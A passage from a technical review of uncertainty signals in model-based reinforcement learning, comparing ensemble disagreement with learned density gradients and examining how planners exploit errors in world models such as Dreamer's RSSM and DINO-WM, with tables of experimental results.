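or, in terms of the smoothed distance with C at zero,

e(x) ≤ e(x_c) + √2 L √( d_σ²(x) + σ² log N ).

If the error at the nearest record is 0.01, L is 0.5 and the input lies 2 units away, the error cannot exceed 1.01. A penalty based on distance can still be smaller than the error, but L limits the shortfall.

The difficulty is finding L. Suh's group suggests estimating it, with statistical confidence limits, from the slopes between pairs of records, where each slope is the difference in error divided by the distance between the two records. These slopes all come from places with data, so they are informative about a region without data only if the error changes about as gradually there.

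Ensemble variance has no comparable bound, because an error that all members share does not affect it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a bound is possible without further assumptions. It proves that, in two idealised training regimes, the training procedure determines the disagreement, and uncertainty from limited knowledge does not appear in the formula. One regime is a linear model with more weights than data points and random starting weights of standard deviation α. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data cover, so the members' predictions at an input x scatter by α times the length of the part of x outside those directions. Doubling α doubles the disagreement but does not change the error of the average prediction. In the other regime, enough training brings every member to the same predictor, so the disagreement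 disappears whether or not that predictor is right.

### Disagreement that falls away from the data

A gradient-based planner also needs an uncertainty penalty that decreases toward the data. Suh and colleagues plot a one-dimensional example in which the variance of a two-member ensemble has local minima outside the data.

Reducing ensemble variance can lead a planner away from the data, because the members' prediction curves can cross outside it. Suppose the data end at x = 1, and beyond that point two members' predictions differ by (x − 1)(3 − x). The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so it is zero at x = 1, rises to 0.25 at x = 2 and returns to zero at x = 3. A planner that starts at 2.5 and moves to reduce the variance goes to 3, where the two members agree but the true value could be anything.

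Unlike the shared errors discussed earlier, these crossings have no cause common to the members, so a larger ensemble should help. Two members that predict n state variables agree exactly where n equations hold. The input contains n state variables plus the action variables, so there are more unknowns than equations. Three members agree only where 2n equations hold, which is usually more than the number of unknowns, so exact agreement by chance is unlikely. But the variance can still have local minima, where a planner that follows its gradient can get stuck.

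### Planning with the slope alone

Computing the exact distance requires a pass through the whole dataset for every input, and a planner evaluates many inputs. Suh's group therefore trained a network to estimate the slope of log p_σ at several noise levels, using the same denoising principle as Boney's group. Their method, Score-Guided Planning, treats the network's output as a constant, adds it to the slope of the reward, and backpropagates the sum through the world model to the actions. Score-Guided Planning is a better test of whether a learned slope resists exploitation than Boney's planners, which differentiated a squared denoising error or only compared its size.

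Neither proof holds as written after the change, as Suh and colleagues acknowledge. A network's output need not be the slope of any function, so there may be no distance that the planner is reducing, and the output could be zero at a point far from every record. The error bound also requires a value for d_σ², which the planner never computes. If L were known, an engineer could restore the bound for a finished plan by computing the exact distance at each step.

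The group found that the choice of noise level, σ, matters a great deal. When σ was low, the network's estimates were poor. Raising it to 0.2 in their test gave good estimates near the data but still bad ones farther out. If σ is too large, the slope points towards the average of all the data. They recommend lowering σ in stages and, before planning, running descent on the learned slope alone to check that it ends near the data. This would reveal a slope that leads elsewhere, but only from the starting points tested.

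*Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a similar slope for latent states. It notes that this slope changes as the agent collects data and retrains its world model, because both change the distribution of stored latent states. The slope may also differ from the one for the states that the policy imagines.

### Sixty steps of cart-pole

In the first experiment, the planner had to swing up the pole in Cartpole in 60 actions and was scored only on the final state. The group trained the world model on a million random samples from a limited region of the state space. Without a penalty, the plan left that region and failed on the true system. With the learned density gradient, Adam found a plan that stayed inside the region and swung the pole up.

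The six-network ensemble did better with CEM than with Adam, even though CEM drew only ten candidates per round and kept four. The group had not expected this result, and they attribute it to local minima in the variance, which CEM can escape because it samples randomly. The ensemble's variance is a more likely obstacle than unreliable derivatives through 60 predicted steps, because Adam worked on a rollout of the same length when it used the density gradient.

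How exploitable an ensemble is depends on the planner. The same disagreement signal can work tolerably well for a planner that compares scores but badly for one that follows gradients.

The comparison is incomplete because the experiment does not show whether CEM would exploit an accurate density signal. CEM needs the value of the smoothed distance, not its gradient, so the group trained another network to predict that value. Every training example required a pass through the full dataset, and the group could not get the network to perform well in a reasonable time. They present the cart-pole results only as plots.

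### Commands in the form of images

The second experiment made an easy problem deliberately high-dimensional. The robot is a dot on a plane that moves by whatever amount the planner commands, but the planner observes it as a 32 × 32 grey image and must also issue each command as a 32 × 32 image. A weighted average of the command image's pixels gives the movement. A 15-step plan contains 15,360 numbers.

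| Penalty and planner | Cost predicted for the plan | Cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None, Adam | 0.80 | 1,862 |
| Learned density slope, Adam | 87.6 | 124.7 |
| Ensemble variance, Adam | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| Ensemble variance, CEM | 2,245 | 2,902 |

The cost is calculated from an estimate of the robot's position that is also a weighted average of pixels, and the unpenalised plan exploited this. For example, two half-bright dots on opposite sides of the goal give the same position as one dot at the goal. The planner produced unrealistic images with an almost perfect predicted cost, but the real cost was over 2,000 times higher. With the density gradient, the real cost was only 42% higher than predicted.

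The ensemble failed in a different way. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) distinguishes ranking error, where the world model gives better scores to plans that do worse in reality, from search error, where the planner misses plans that the model itself would score better. Adam's plan with the ensemble had a predicted cost of 4,032, so it looked bad even under the model, and its real cost was lower than predicted. Suh and colleagues report that the optimiser got trapped in local minima with unrealistic images. This is mostly search error. It shows that ensemble variance can be very hard to minimise, which is a different fault from giving a low penalty to a plan that looks good only under the model.

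CEM found a plan with a lower predicted cost than Adam's but a higher real cost, the reverse of the order in Cartpole. Suh's group blame the number of variables, since random samples in 15,360 dimensions rarely improve on one another. Part of this disadvantage comes from the task's design, because the movements underlying the images amount to only 30 numbers. Memory limits also restricted CEM to five networks, while Adam had ten. The group report one cost per method and no spread, so the gap between the ensemble's two results may not be stable, but the density gradient's advantage over both is more than tenfold.

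### A real box and an unseen hole

In the hardware experiment, the group used 750 transitions recorded from about 100 demonstrations of a robot pushing a box. The state consisted of the positions of the pusher and of the motion-capture markers on the box. Real markers stay at fixed distances from one another, but the learned model was not constrained to preserve those distances, and in unpenalised rollouts the predicted box lost its shape. The density gradient moved the predicted markers back into a physically possible arrangement.

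In the box-pushing experiment, the average final cost over five trials for each of three goals was between 7.7 and 9.1 with the penalty and between 35.9 and 61.4 without it. This is good evidence that a learned density gradient can work with little data. But the experiment didn't include an ensemble, so it doesn't help compare density gradients with ensemble disagreement.

A small simulation in the appendix compares density gradients and ensemble disagreement more directly. A point robot moves exactly as commanded everywhere except in a hole, where it cannot move. The dataset contains nothing from inside the hole, so every ensemble member learns the simple rule that holds outside and applies it inside as well. The variance of their predictions stays low, so the planner takes the route through the hole and the robot gets stuck. Score-Guided Planning goes around the hole because the hole is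 far from the data.

The ensemble members share this error, so it should affect any planner, whereas a local minimum affects only some. CEM would find the same low variance in the hole, and a larger ensemble of similar networks would very probably learn the same rule.

The hole also shows that the Lipschitz bound may be of little use in practice. A model that has learned the outside rule perfectly has no error at any record, so an estimate of L from the slopes between pairs of records would be zero. But the error jumps at the edge of the hole, so no finite L describes it. The planner avoided the hole because distance from the data is large there, regardless of the model's error.

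The density signal also has a blind spot in the same simulation. When σ was too large, the learned slope pointed into the hole, because the average of the data lies there. For data spread evenly around a ring of radius R, the centre becomes the densest point of the noised data once σ exceeds about 0.71R. The plan also depended on λ. Values between about 0.01 and 1 gave good results, but a much smaller value let the robot enter the hole and a much larger one kept it from making progress.

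### Scores on D4RL

The group also ran Score-Guided Planning on nine D4RL datasets, some of them for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Each dataset comes from a random policy, a half-trained ("medium") policy, or a mixture of medium and expert behaviour.

| Dataset | Score-Guided Planning | MOPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random | 31.3 | 35.4 | 2.1 |
| Hopper, random | 12.3 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
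| Walker2d, random | 15.6 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 46.6 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 60.6 | 28.0 | 52.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 36.2 | 17.8 | 75.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 61.6 | 63.3 | 55.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 109.2 | 23.7 | 52.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 103.0 | 44.6 | 107.5 |

Score-Guided Planning beat MOPO on seven of the nine datasets, in one case by more than 85 points. Suh and colleagues emphasize this result as support for using density gradients over ensembles. Score-Guided Planning lost to MOPO on Half-cheetah with random data, and on Walker2d with medium data it scored less than half as much as plain imitation. Conservative Q-learning, which has no world model, averaged 59.3 over the nine datasets, compared with 52.9 for Score-Guided Planning and 31.2 for MOPO.

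The lead over MOPO is hard to credit to the uncertainty signal, because nearly everything else differs too. MOPO trains a policy over many updates, while Score-Guided Planning optimises a five-step plan before every action, with 50 iterations of Adam. Such a short plan gives model errors little time to compound and the optimiser few actions to adjust. Score-Guided Planning also tunes λ for each environment, between 0.001 and 0.1. MOPO's penalty uses predicted variance rather than ensemble disagreement, although Yu and colleagues found that the two performed comparably on D4RL.

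The MOPO scores also come from its original settings. Lu and colleagues searched for better settings and mostly ended up with penalties based on the spread of the whole ensemble, which matched the model's true errors best. MOPO's scores therefore probably understate how well an ensemble signal can work.

Imitation could explain much of Score-Guided Planning's lead over MOPO. As λ grows, the reward stops mattering and the planner seeks out recorded states and actions, which Suh's group describe as a form of imitation learning when the data come from an expert. On the three random datasets, which contain nothing worth imitating, Score-Guided Planning and MOPO average almost the same, 19.7 and 20.2. On the other six they average 69.5 and 36.6, but imitation alone averages 64.3. A penalty that keeps the agent near competent behaviour would produce this pattern even if planners could exploit it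 as easily as they exploit an ensemble penalty.

A cleaner test would keep the agent fixed and change only the penalty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* keeps MOPO's agent fixed but compares types of world model rather than penalties.

### What the density penalty gives up

The main limitation that Suh and colleagues acknowledge is that their method discourages extrapolation by design. If the ground inside the unseen hole were ordinary, the ensemble's straight route would be correct and the detour unnecessary. In MOPO's jumping task, a useful policy had to go beyond the recorded behaviour. An agent cannot tell from any dataset which of the two situations it faces, so the choice between the signals depends partly on whether a designer trusts the networks to extrapolate and on how harmful a mistake would be.

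The restriction applies to single states and actions rather than whole plans. In another test, half of the demonstrations ran from the bottom left to the top right and half from the top left to the bottom right. To get from the bottom left to the bottom right, the planner joined the first part of one path to the second part of the other. Planning took one to two seconds per iteration, which is slow for a robot that must replan constantly, and the group did not test the method in noisy environments.

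### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, but *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) bears on parts of the argument. It measures how well disagreement ranks the prediction errors of an image-based world model, using five training seeds. The correlation was 0.678 under the actions of a policy trained for the task and 0.027 under random actions. A follow-up found that the correlation weakened as the starting situation departed from the training data, and also as the later actions did. This fits the view that disagreement is least reliable far from the data, where a warning would be most useful to a planner.

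Gradient-based planning may work better than the ensemble's results with Adam suggest. *Dream-MPC* (2026) observes that the few earlier attempts to plan with gradients through world models did worse than gradient-free planning. But Cai and colleagues tested a planner that combined the two approaches on 52 trained world models, without any uncertainty penalty. In each round of CEM, they moved the best eight candidates by two short gradient steps, and they compared this with using the same planning budget for extra samples. On ten models for which an earlier check had predicted large improvements, the gradient steps raised the return by 67.8 points on average. On the other 42, the average change was 0.2, although a few got worse. The largest gains came on simulated humanoids and dogs, which have the most action variables. This is consistent with Suh's argument that gradients scale better. The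 plans covered only three steps and the gradient steps were small, so the search was unlikely to move far into unfamiliar regions.

CEM is also vulnerable to errors in the world model. In a separate experiment on two simulated robots, Cai and colleagues replaced the candidates that the model ranked best in the first round with those that were best in the simulator. The model still ranked all later candidates. The final plan's real cost fell in all 12 runs, so a ranking error in the first round of CEM can still harm the plan three rounds later.

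Combining the two signals may work better than choosing between them. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, an equal mixture of disagreement and a score for closeness to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone. The mixture would probably have flagged the unseen hole, where the ensemble members agree but the data are far away. But a planner optimising against the mixture would search for plans on which both signals are low, and the ranking test did not include such a search.

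## Imagined rollouts that look familiar while their error grows

In some image-based world models, long imagined rollouts drift back to familiar states regardless of what the robot would really have done, so the uncertainty signal falls while the prediction gets worse. A planner may therefore find plans with mistakenly low uncertainty without having to search for them. The evidence comes mainly from Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that train their policies on imagined rollouts.

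### Prediction with and without images

Dreamer uses a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a design that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. Its latent state has two parts: h, a memory that the network updates deterministically, and z, a random sample that covers what the memory leaves open. Each step updates the memory and then draws z in one of two ways:

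h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t) if no image is available,

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, o_t) if the agent has a new image o_t.

While the robot acts, the encoder q uses each new image to correct the latent state predicted by the transition model p. During imagination there are no images, so each z comes from p alone and the next step builds on it. Hafner and colleagues found that planning worked well only when the transition model had both deterministic and stochastic parts. They warn that a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, which makes its errors easy for a planner to exploit.

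Training teaches the model to reconstruct the images from the latent states. It also reduces the KL divergence between q and p, so that p learns to predict what the encoder would produce one step later. The standard objective never trains p on a chain of its own predictions. Hafner's group devised a multi-step objective to fix this, although their final agent did not need it.

All of p's training targets are therefore encoder outputs for recorded images. If p receives a latent state unlike any in training, it may well still produce an output that resembles those targets. That would explain the results below, but no one has proved it.

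### Disagreement over fifty imagined steps

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement rises when such rollouts go wrong. For each of two versions of the RSSM, with a Gaussian or a categorical z, they trained agents on four simulated tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a cheetah, hopping on one leg and running on two). Each task had five agents with different random seeds, each trained for a million environment steps. They also trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used the disagreement between the predicted distributions as the uncertainty signal.

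The researchers collected rollouts with each trained policy and picked the ten latent states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten new 50-step rollouts from each state, for a total of 500 per task for each type of start. An extra decoder converted the latent states into body positions, and the simulator executed the same actions to show where the body would really have been.

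With an image at every step, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and the large errors at unfamiliar starts shrank as the images came in. Without images, the physical error grew from both types of start, but disagreement did not. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low and steady. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the familiar level, while the physical error remained high. The decoder is unlikely to have caused these errors, since it was accurate for familiar starts as long as images corrected the latent state.

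The group defined "unfamiliar" starts as those where the five networks disagreed most. Disagreement selected at its highest values will tend to fall afterwards, which could explain part of the drop but not the growing error. The test also leaves out any strange state on which all five networks wrongly agree.

Berger and colleagues attribute the drop to an attractor, a region of latent space towards which rollouts move. For the best agent on each task, they projected the latent states onto two dimensions and plotted the typical direction of movement at each point. On the cheetah task, a rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow of ordinary behaviour. Plots for the other tasks look similar. The group acknowledge that this part of the evidence is qualitative. The Gaussian version's latent state has 230 numbers, and states that are close together in a two-dimensional projection can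 be far apart in the full space.

For contrast, they plotted rollouts from an ensemble that predicts physical state variables such as joint angles and speeds, the kind of model that MOPO uses. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its members disagreed strongly. This failure is easy to catch because the penalty rises with the error. The comparison is loose, though, because the physical ensemble came from a different training method and a different simulated cheetah, and because the group displayed the rollout with the highest average disagreement for each model. That choice guaranteed high disagreement in the physical example. It also makes the RSSM's return to familiar states more striking, since the group had picked the rollout least likely to show it.

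### Small errors per step, a large error in total

Ensemble disagreement estimates how wrong the model may be about one step from a given state, but a plan's score depends on the error of the whole trajectory. A made-up example shows how these two errors can differ even if the ensemble estimates one-step error perfectly.

Let position 0 stand for normal running and position 8 for a robot stuck on its back. The robot actually stays where it is, but the world model predicts that it moves halfway to 0 at every step. The ensemble's disagreement at each step is a tenth of the position where that step starts.

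| Step | Real position | Predicted position | Error of this step alone | Disagreement | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.5 |

Disagreement is always a fifth of the current step's error, so it ranks the steps perfectly by that error. Yet it falls towards zero as the total error climbs towards 8. Joint error does not cause this. By the fourth step, the members agree and are nearly right about what would happen next from the predicted position, but the robot is not at that position.

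Now suppose each step earns a reward of 10 minus the distance from 0. Over 50 steps, the model predicts a return of about 492, but the robot earns 100. The disagreement over the rollout adds up to only 1.6, so λ would have to be about 245 to cancel the overestimate. For a ten-step rollout, 45 would be enough. The required λ grows with the length of the plan because a single bad step near the start reduces the reward of every later step.

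This fits the proof in *MOPO*, which multiplies each one-step error by the largest future loss it could cause. It also shows why the λ of 1 or 5 in MOPO's experiments could be far too small for a long rollout of this kind. A stopping rule like MOReL's works better here, because any threshold below 0.8 would end the rollout at the first step, before the steps with low disagreement.

Berger's plots show disagreement step by step, which makes the steady disagreement from familiar starts look more alarming than it is. If every step has the same small error, the total error grows, and so does the planner's total penalty. Unfamiliar starts are the harder problem because most of the penalty comes from the first few steps, while the false rewards continue to the end.

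### Hidden errors and what policy training does with them

Even without any search against the uncertainty signal, the model's error may go undetected because its predictions return to familiar states. Policy training may then make this worse by favouring actions that lead to such errors when the false rollouts have high predicted reward.

*Biased Dreams* shows the model itself masking its error. Disagreement fell even though the agents trained without an uncertainty penalty that would have pushed their policies to lower it.

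The paper has only indirect evidence about policy training. Berger and colleagues ran imagined rollouts from 1,000 random starts for each trained agent and compared the predicted reward with the reward from the same actions in the simulator. The model consistently overestimated reward without images, but its predictions were accurate when it received an image at every step. They suggest that the attractor regions coincide with high-reward behaviour. This is plausible because once an agent has learned to run, its later data consists mostly of good running, so a rollout that drifts towards the most common data also drifts towards high reward.

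However, the policies in this test had learned from imagined rollouts, so training had already selected them for high predicted reward. That selection alone could explain some of the overestimate. To find out how much, one could replay the actions of a policy trained without the world model, or track the overestimate as policy training continues. The paper reports neither, and its claim about the effect on policy learning is suitably tentative. As in Boney's runs from scratch, the agents also kept collecting real data, which may have removed some errors that an offline agent would keep.

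If a designer added a disagreement penalty to such a model, the worked example suggests that a policy could exploit it by taking one heavily penalized step into an unfamiliar state. The model would then jump to a familiar, rewarding state, where the policy could collect false rewards with almost no penalty. Nobody appears to have tested whether policies learn to do this in an RSSM.

### A safety filter that keeps the worst step

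Berger and colleagues count Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, among those who assume that latent disagreement remains informative over long rollouts. Their filter monitors a robot's intended actions and overrides any that its world model, also an RSSM, predicts will lead to trouble. It treats high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. If ℓ(z) is a safety margin that turns negative at a known failure, u the disagreement and ε a threshold, the margin becomes

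ℓ̃ = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. Leaving aside a discount factor, the value of a state is then

V = min{ ℓ̃, max_a V′ },

where V′ is the value of the next state. Because V is a minimum over time, one step above the threshold makes the whole rollout unsafe, however familiar the later steps look. In the example of the stuck robot, a threshold of 0.5 would condemn the plan at once with no λ to tune. The design therefore avoids part of the problem that Berger's group describe, provided that the first bad step crosses the threshold. It offers no protection when a rollout starts from a familiar state and accumulates many small errors.

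Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction. For a simulated car, they took 500 held-out trajectories, found the 95th percentile of disagreement within each, and used the 476th smallest value as ε. This gives at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of the steps in a new trajectory of the same kind will pass. Like the calibration Seo and Bajcsy later used for their density score, this one limits only false alarms.

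The uncertainty signal is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, a refined measure of ensemble disagreement. It equals the entropy of the members' pooled predictions minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, so noise that every member predicts does not count as epistemic uncertainty.

### Density on latent states

A density signal would probably do no better on these rollouts, because predicted states that drift into a region full of training data will have high density whether or not they are correct. This is an inference for Berger's long rollouts, since the group did not measure density and judged how well the data supported a region partly by how low the disagreement was there. But Seo and colleagues tested density on latent states in a closely related setting.

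The car's world model was trained on 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered two strips at the edges of the arena. Entering those strips was then defined as failure, so the filter had to infer the danger from uncertainty alone. The density signals came from a normalizing flow applied either to the predicted latent state or to a latent state together with the action. Every threshold was calibrated on the same held-out data.

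| Signal | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged safe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of latent state | 99.3% | 43.8% | 64.0% |
| Density of latent state and action | 98.1% | 12.3% | 76.9% |
| Largest predicted spread (as in MOPO) | 78.5% | 11.9% | 79.0% |
| Variance of the members' predictions | 88.8% | 2.8% | 93.8% |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 93.1% | 4.9% | 96.7% |

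Using the density of the latent state alone failed badly. The group attributes this to the model projecting unfamiliar situations onto familiar latent states. In one illustration, the imagined car drives into a danger zone missing from the data and reappears somewhere safe. A density model that receives only the later state can't detect the error. Also giving it the action and the state where the step starts removed most of the misses.

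The test also involved search, because the filter's policy learned to choose actions that avoid flagged steps. The search was modest, with three possible steering commands and at most 20 imagined steps, but it may explain why the density of state and action failed in nearly a quarter of the runs even though its count of misjudged states looks acceptable.

The comparison depends heavily on the threshold. When Seo's group raised the threshold for the Jensen–Rényi signal by 0.3, it classified 98.7% of safe states as safe, about the same as the two density signals, but it also classified 56.1% of unsafe states as safe. The density of state and action misclassified only 12.3% of unsafe states. So the ensemble did better at the calibrated thresholds, but the table doesn't establish that it ranks states better overall.

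On other tasks the gap was smaller. In a simulation where a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, the arm failed in 41% of 1,000 runs with no filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, 24% with a density signal, 20% with the Jensen–Rényi signal and 18% with plain ensemble variance. The paper's text reports the Jensen–Rényi version as having the lowest failure rate. Plain variance failed least often, but it left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for Jensen–Rényi. In a second test with the car, which had to avoid a circle that the data covered poorly, adding disagreement cut the share of unsafe states judged safe from 30% to 5%. It also raised the share of safe runs from 181 difficult starts from 63% to 82%. However, this version used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the arena, and a real robot would not have that information.

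The group also ran the filter on a real arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and the filter reduced the number of collapses. They caution that the prediction for a familiar transition can still be wrong, and that an ensemble trained separately from the world model may not reflect that model's errors.

### Scoring the jump itself

Since a false jump can end in a perfectly ordinary state, it makes sense to score the transition instead of the destination. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, do this with the density p(z′ | z) of the next latent state given the current one. They divide a world model's hallucinations, their term for predictions that could not really happen, into states that no action could reach from here and states that a different action would have reached. By Bayes' rule,

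p(z′ | z, a) ∝ p(z′ | z) · p(a | z, z′).

The factor p(z′ | z) is small for unreachable states, and p(a | z, z′) is small when the action does not match the transition. A denoising network learns the gradient of log p(z′ | z) from real transitions, and the norm of that gradient is the warning score.

On two navigation tasks, using an image-based model that is not an RSSM, the score was higher for a hallucinated prediction than for a correct one up to 80% of the time, without using the action. It did better than a density baseline built from a single Gaussian. In the stuck-robot example, a score of this kind should rise at the first jump from 8 to 4, though it would have to extrapolate because position 8 is missing from the data. Once the rollout is near 0, each further step is ordinary, so the score would drop, as disagreement does.

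Alrasheed and colleagues also found that part of the error lies along the surface that contains the real latent states. A denoiser moves inputs back towards that surface, so it has little to correct when a prediction has shifted from one real state to another. Their tests did not include a planner optimizing for a low score.

### Is hallucination predictable?

Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, they argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, and that signals from inside the world model reveal where coverage is thin. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on video from 200 simulated tasks. The model is in the style of Dreamer 4, which replaces the RSSM with a transformer.

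Hansen and Wang's three predictors do not need an ensemble. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the result is from the original latent state. The second measures how much the model's prediction changes during the last stages of denoising. The third runs the prediction from several random noise seeds and measures the spread of the results. Hansen and Wang divide each score by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three.

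On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each predictor had a rank correlation of around −0.80 with how much the rollout improved on repeating the last frame. The predictors scored 0.92 to 0.94 at flagging rollouts that did no better than a repeated frame, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A density signal, the distance to the nearest training examples, scored 0.73.

Motion may explain much of this success. A repeated frame is hard to beat when the scene barely moves, so the label itself depends on motion, and average motion alone scored 0.93. The predictors clearly outperformed average motion only on a different label, which marks cases where the model ignores the action (0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80). Because average motion has only one value per task, its high score suggests that the test largely measures which tasks the model handles badly, and to a lesser extent when a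 given rollout goes wrong.

Better evidence comes from tasks the model had never seen, where the decode-and-encode score averaged 3.86, compared with 1.33 on ten familiar tasks. If the model mapped unfamiliar scenes onto familiar ones, it did not do so completely enough to remove the signal. The score could still be low for a rollout that has settled into a familiar but false scene, because decoding and encoding should leave such a scene almost unchanged. Hansen and Wang describe such failures, including a ball that reappears in play after a point in Pong, but they did not test 50-step rollouts or starts like those in *Biased Dreams*.

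The claim that hallucination is preventable rests on collecting more data. Hansen and Wang used a planner to find action sequences with a high decode-and-encode score, ran them in the simulator and retrained the model on the results. With 50 such trajectories for each new task, the average task score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 for data from expert policies or human players. Searching for high scores helps here because retraining on the real outcomes corrects the errors the search finds, whereas a penalised planner searches for low scores.

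## Longer searches that turn good plans into false ones in image-based world models

In Berger's long rollouts, predictions drifted back to familiar states without a planner. When a robot plans towards a goal image, the planner steers predictions there by keeping the action sequences whose predicted future looks most like a real picture. Tian and colleagues measured how often such a search finds a plan that works and then abandons it for one that fails. Boney's group reported only the final plan from its long reactor search, so its results can't show whether the search made this switch.

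Tian's group used world models that other researchers had released. DINO-WM predicts the features that DINOv2, a fixed vision network, extracts from images. LeWM trains its own image encoder along with the predictor, and JEPA-WM is a third, similar latent model. In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Each model predicts one latent state for every block of five actions, and a plan covers five blocks, or 25 actions.

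### The plan after every iteration

Most benchmarks let the agent replan and report whether it eventually reached the goal. Tian's group instead ran a single CEM search per problem, with the usual 300 candidates and 30 iterations. After every iteration, they executed the current plan in the simulator from the same starting point. They recorded each plan's predicted cost, which is essentially the distance between its predicted final state and the goal, and its true cost, which is the same distance measured from the image the simulator produced.

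On Wall with DINO-WM, the share of the 148 problems solved rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30. When the search ran for 60 iterations, the final share was 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling, by a factor of 30 to 200 over 30 iterations on the three tasks, so the plans scored better under the model while they were getting worse. With LeWM, success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, with 200 problems each. Those two declines are small, and the starting figure is biased upward because it is the best of thirty measurements.

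Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but its execution does not, and genuine if its execution does. They define the adversarial rate of a planner as

(problems that some iteration's plan solves but the final plan fails) / (problems that some iteration's plan solves).

On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration but had lost 64 of them (52%) by the end. It lost 16% on Cube (25 of 152) and 7% on TwoRoom (12 of 165). Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the loss rate ranged from 0% to 68%. Seven combinations lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) had the highest rate. It samples action sequences as CEM does but averages them with weights based on their scores.

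The adversarial rate can be high even when plans don't deteriorate. If every plan had a 50% chance of success, nearly every problem would have at least one success among thirty plans, and the last plan would fail on half of them, giving an adversarial rate of about 50%. Some such random variation occurred in the experiments. On Wall, 82% of problems had a working plan at some iteration, but no single iteration solved more than 56%. On Cube, CEM lost 25 problems it had solved earlier, but its total was only about nine lower at the end than at its best iteration, so it must have gained others. The 16% rate for Cube therefore includes a good deal of this variation. Random variation cannot explain the steady fall in the success rate on Wall from 0.56 to 0.39 to 0.28.

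Tian's group could compare a lost working plan with the failing plan that replaced it on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. In every case, the world model assigned the failing plan a lower predicted cost. This is what Cai and colleagues call a ranking error, and a better search would not correct it.

Agrawal and colleagues measured a near-zero gap for CEM in PointMaze, where Tian's group also found that CEM lost none of its 50 solved problems. That result is little evidence of how robust CEM is in Wall, where it lost over half of its solved problems with the same type of world model.

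### How much of a predicted improvement is real

To see how the search goes wrong, Tian and colleagues executed 50 of the candidates from one iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10 on Wall, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. By iteration 20, this had fallen to 44%.

If errors were independent of true costs, this percentage would be h², the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. At 85%, the variance of the candidates' true costs would be about 5.7 times that of the model's errors, and at 44% only about 0.8 times. The percentage can fall even if the errors stay the same size, because CEM discards the poor candidates in every round. The remaining candidates have more similar true costs, so the model's errors determine more of the ranking.

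But independent errors would not make the plans worse. As long as any part of a predicted improvement is real, choosing the lowest predicted costs should still lower the true cost a little, but on Wall the true cost rose. Perhaps the 44% averages problems where the ranking is still useful with others where it has reversed. Predicted cost may also stop tracking true cost among the 30 best candidates, the only ones that shape the next round. Tian's group did not report the figure separately for those 30.

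Ordinary checks on a world model can miss these failures. When Tian's group recalculated some internal statistics of the LeWM model for TwoRoom, its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a platform for testing world models, found that prediction error correlated poorly with planning success for both models it examined. Replanning also hides the failures. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to degrade, and CEM solved 88% of the problems with a second plan.

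### Testing whether a score can recognise a false plan

Tian and colleagues tested whether a density signal could flag the false plans. They used problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration, where each later plan either still worked or had turned false. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing plan has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The "best other novelty score" is the best of several methods, including one from *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025).

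| Score | Computed from | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | Predicted states | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance to nearest training example | Last predicted state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best other novelty score | Predicted states | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action | Actions | 0.61 | 0.50 |
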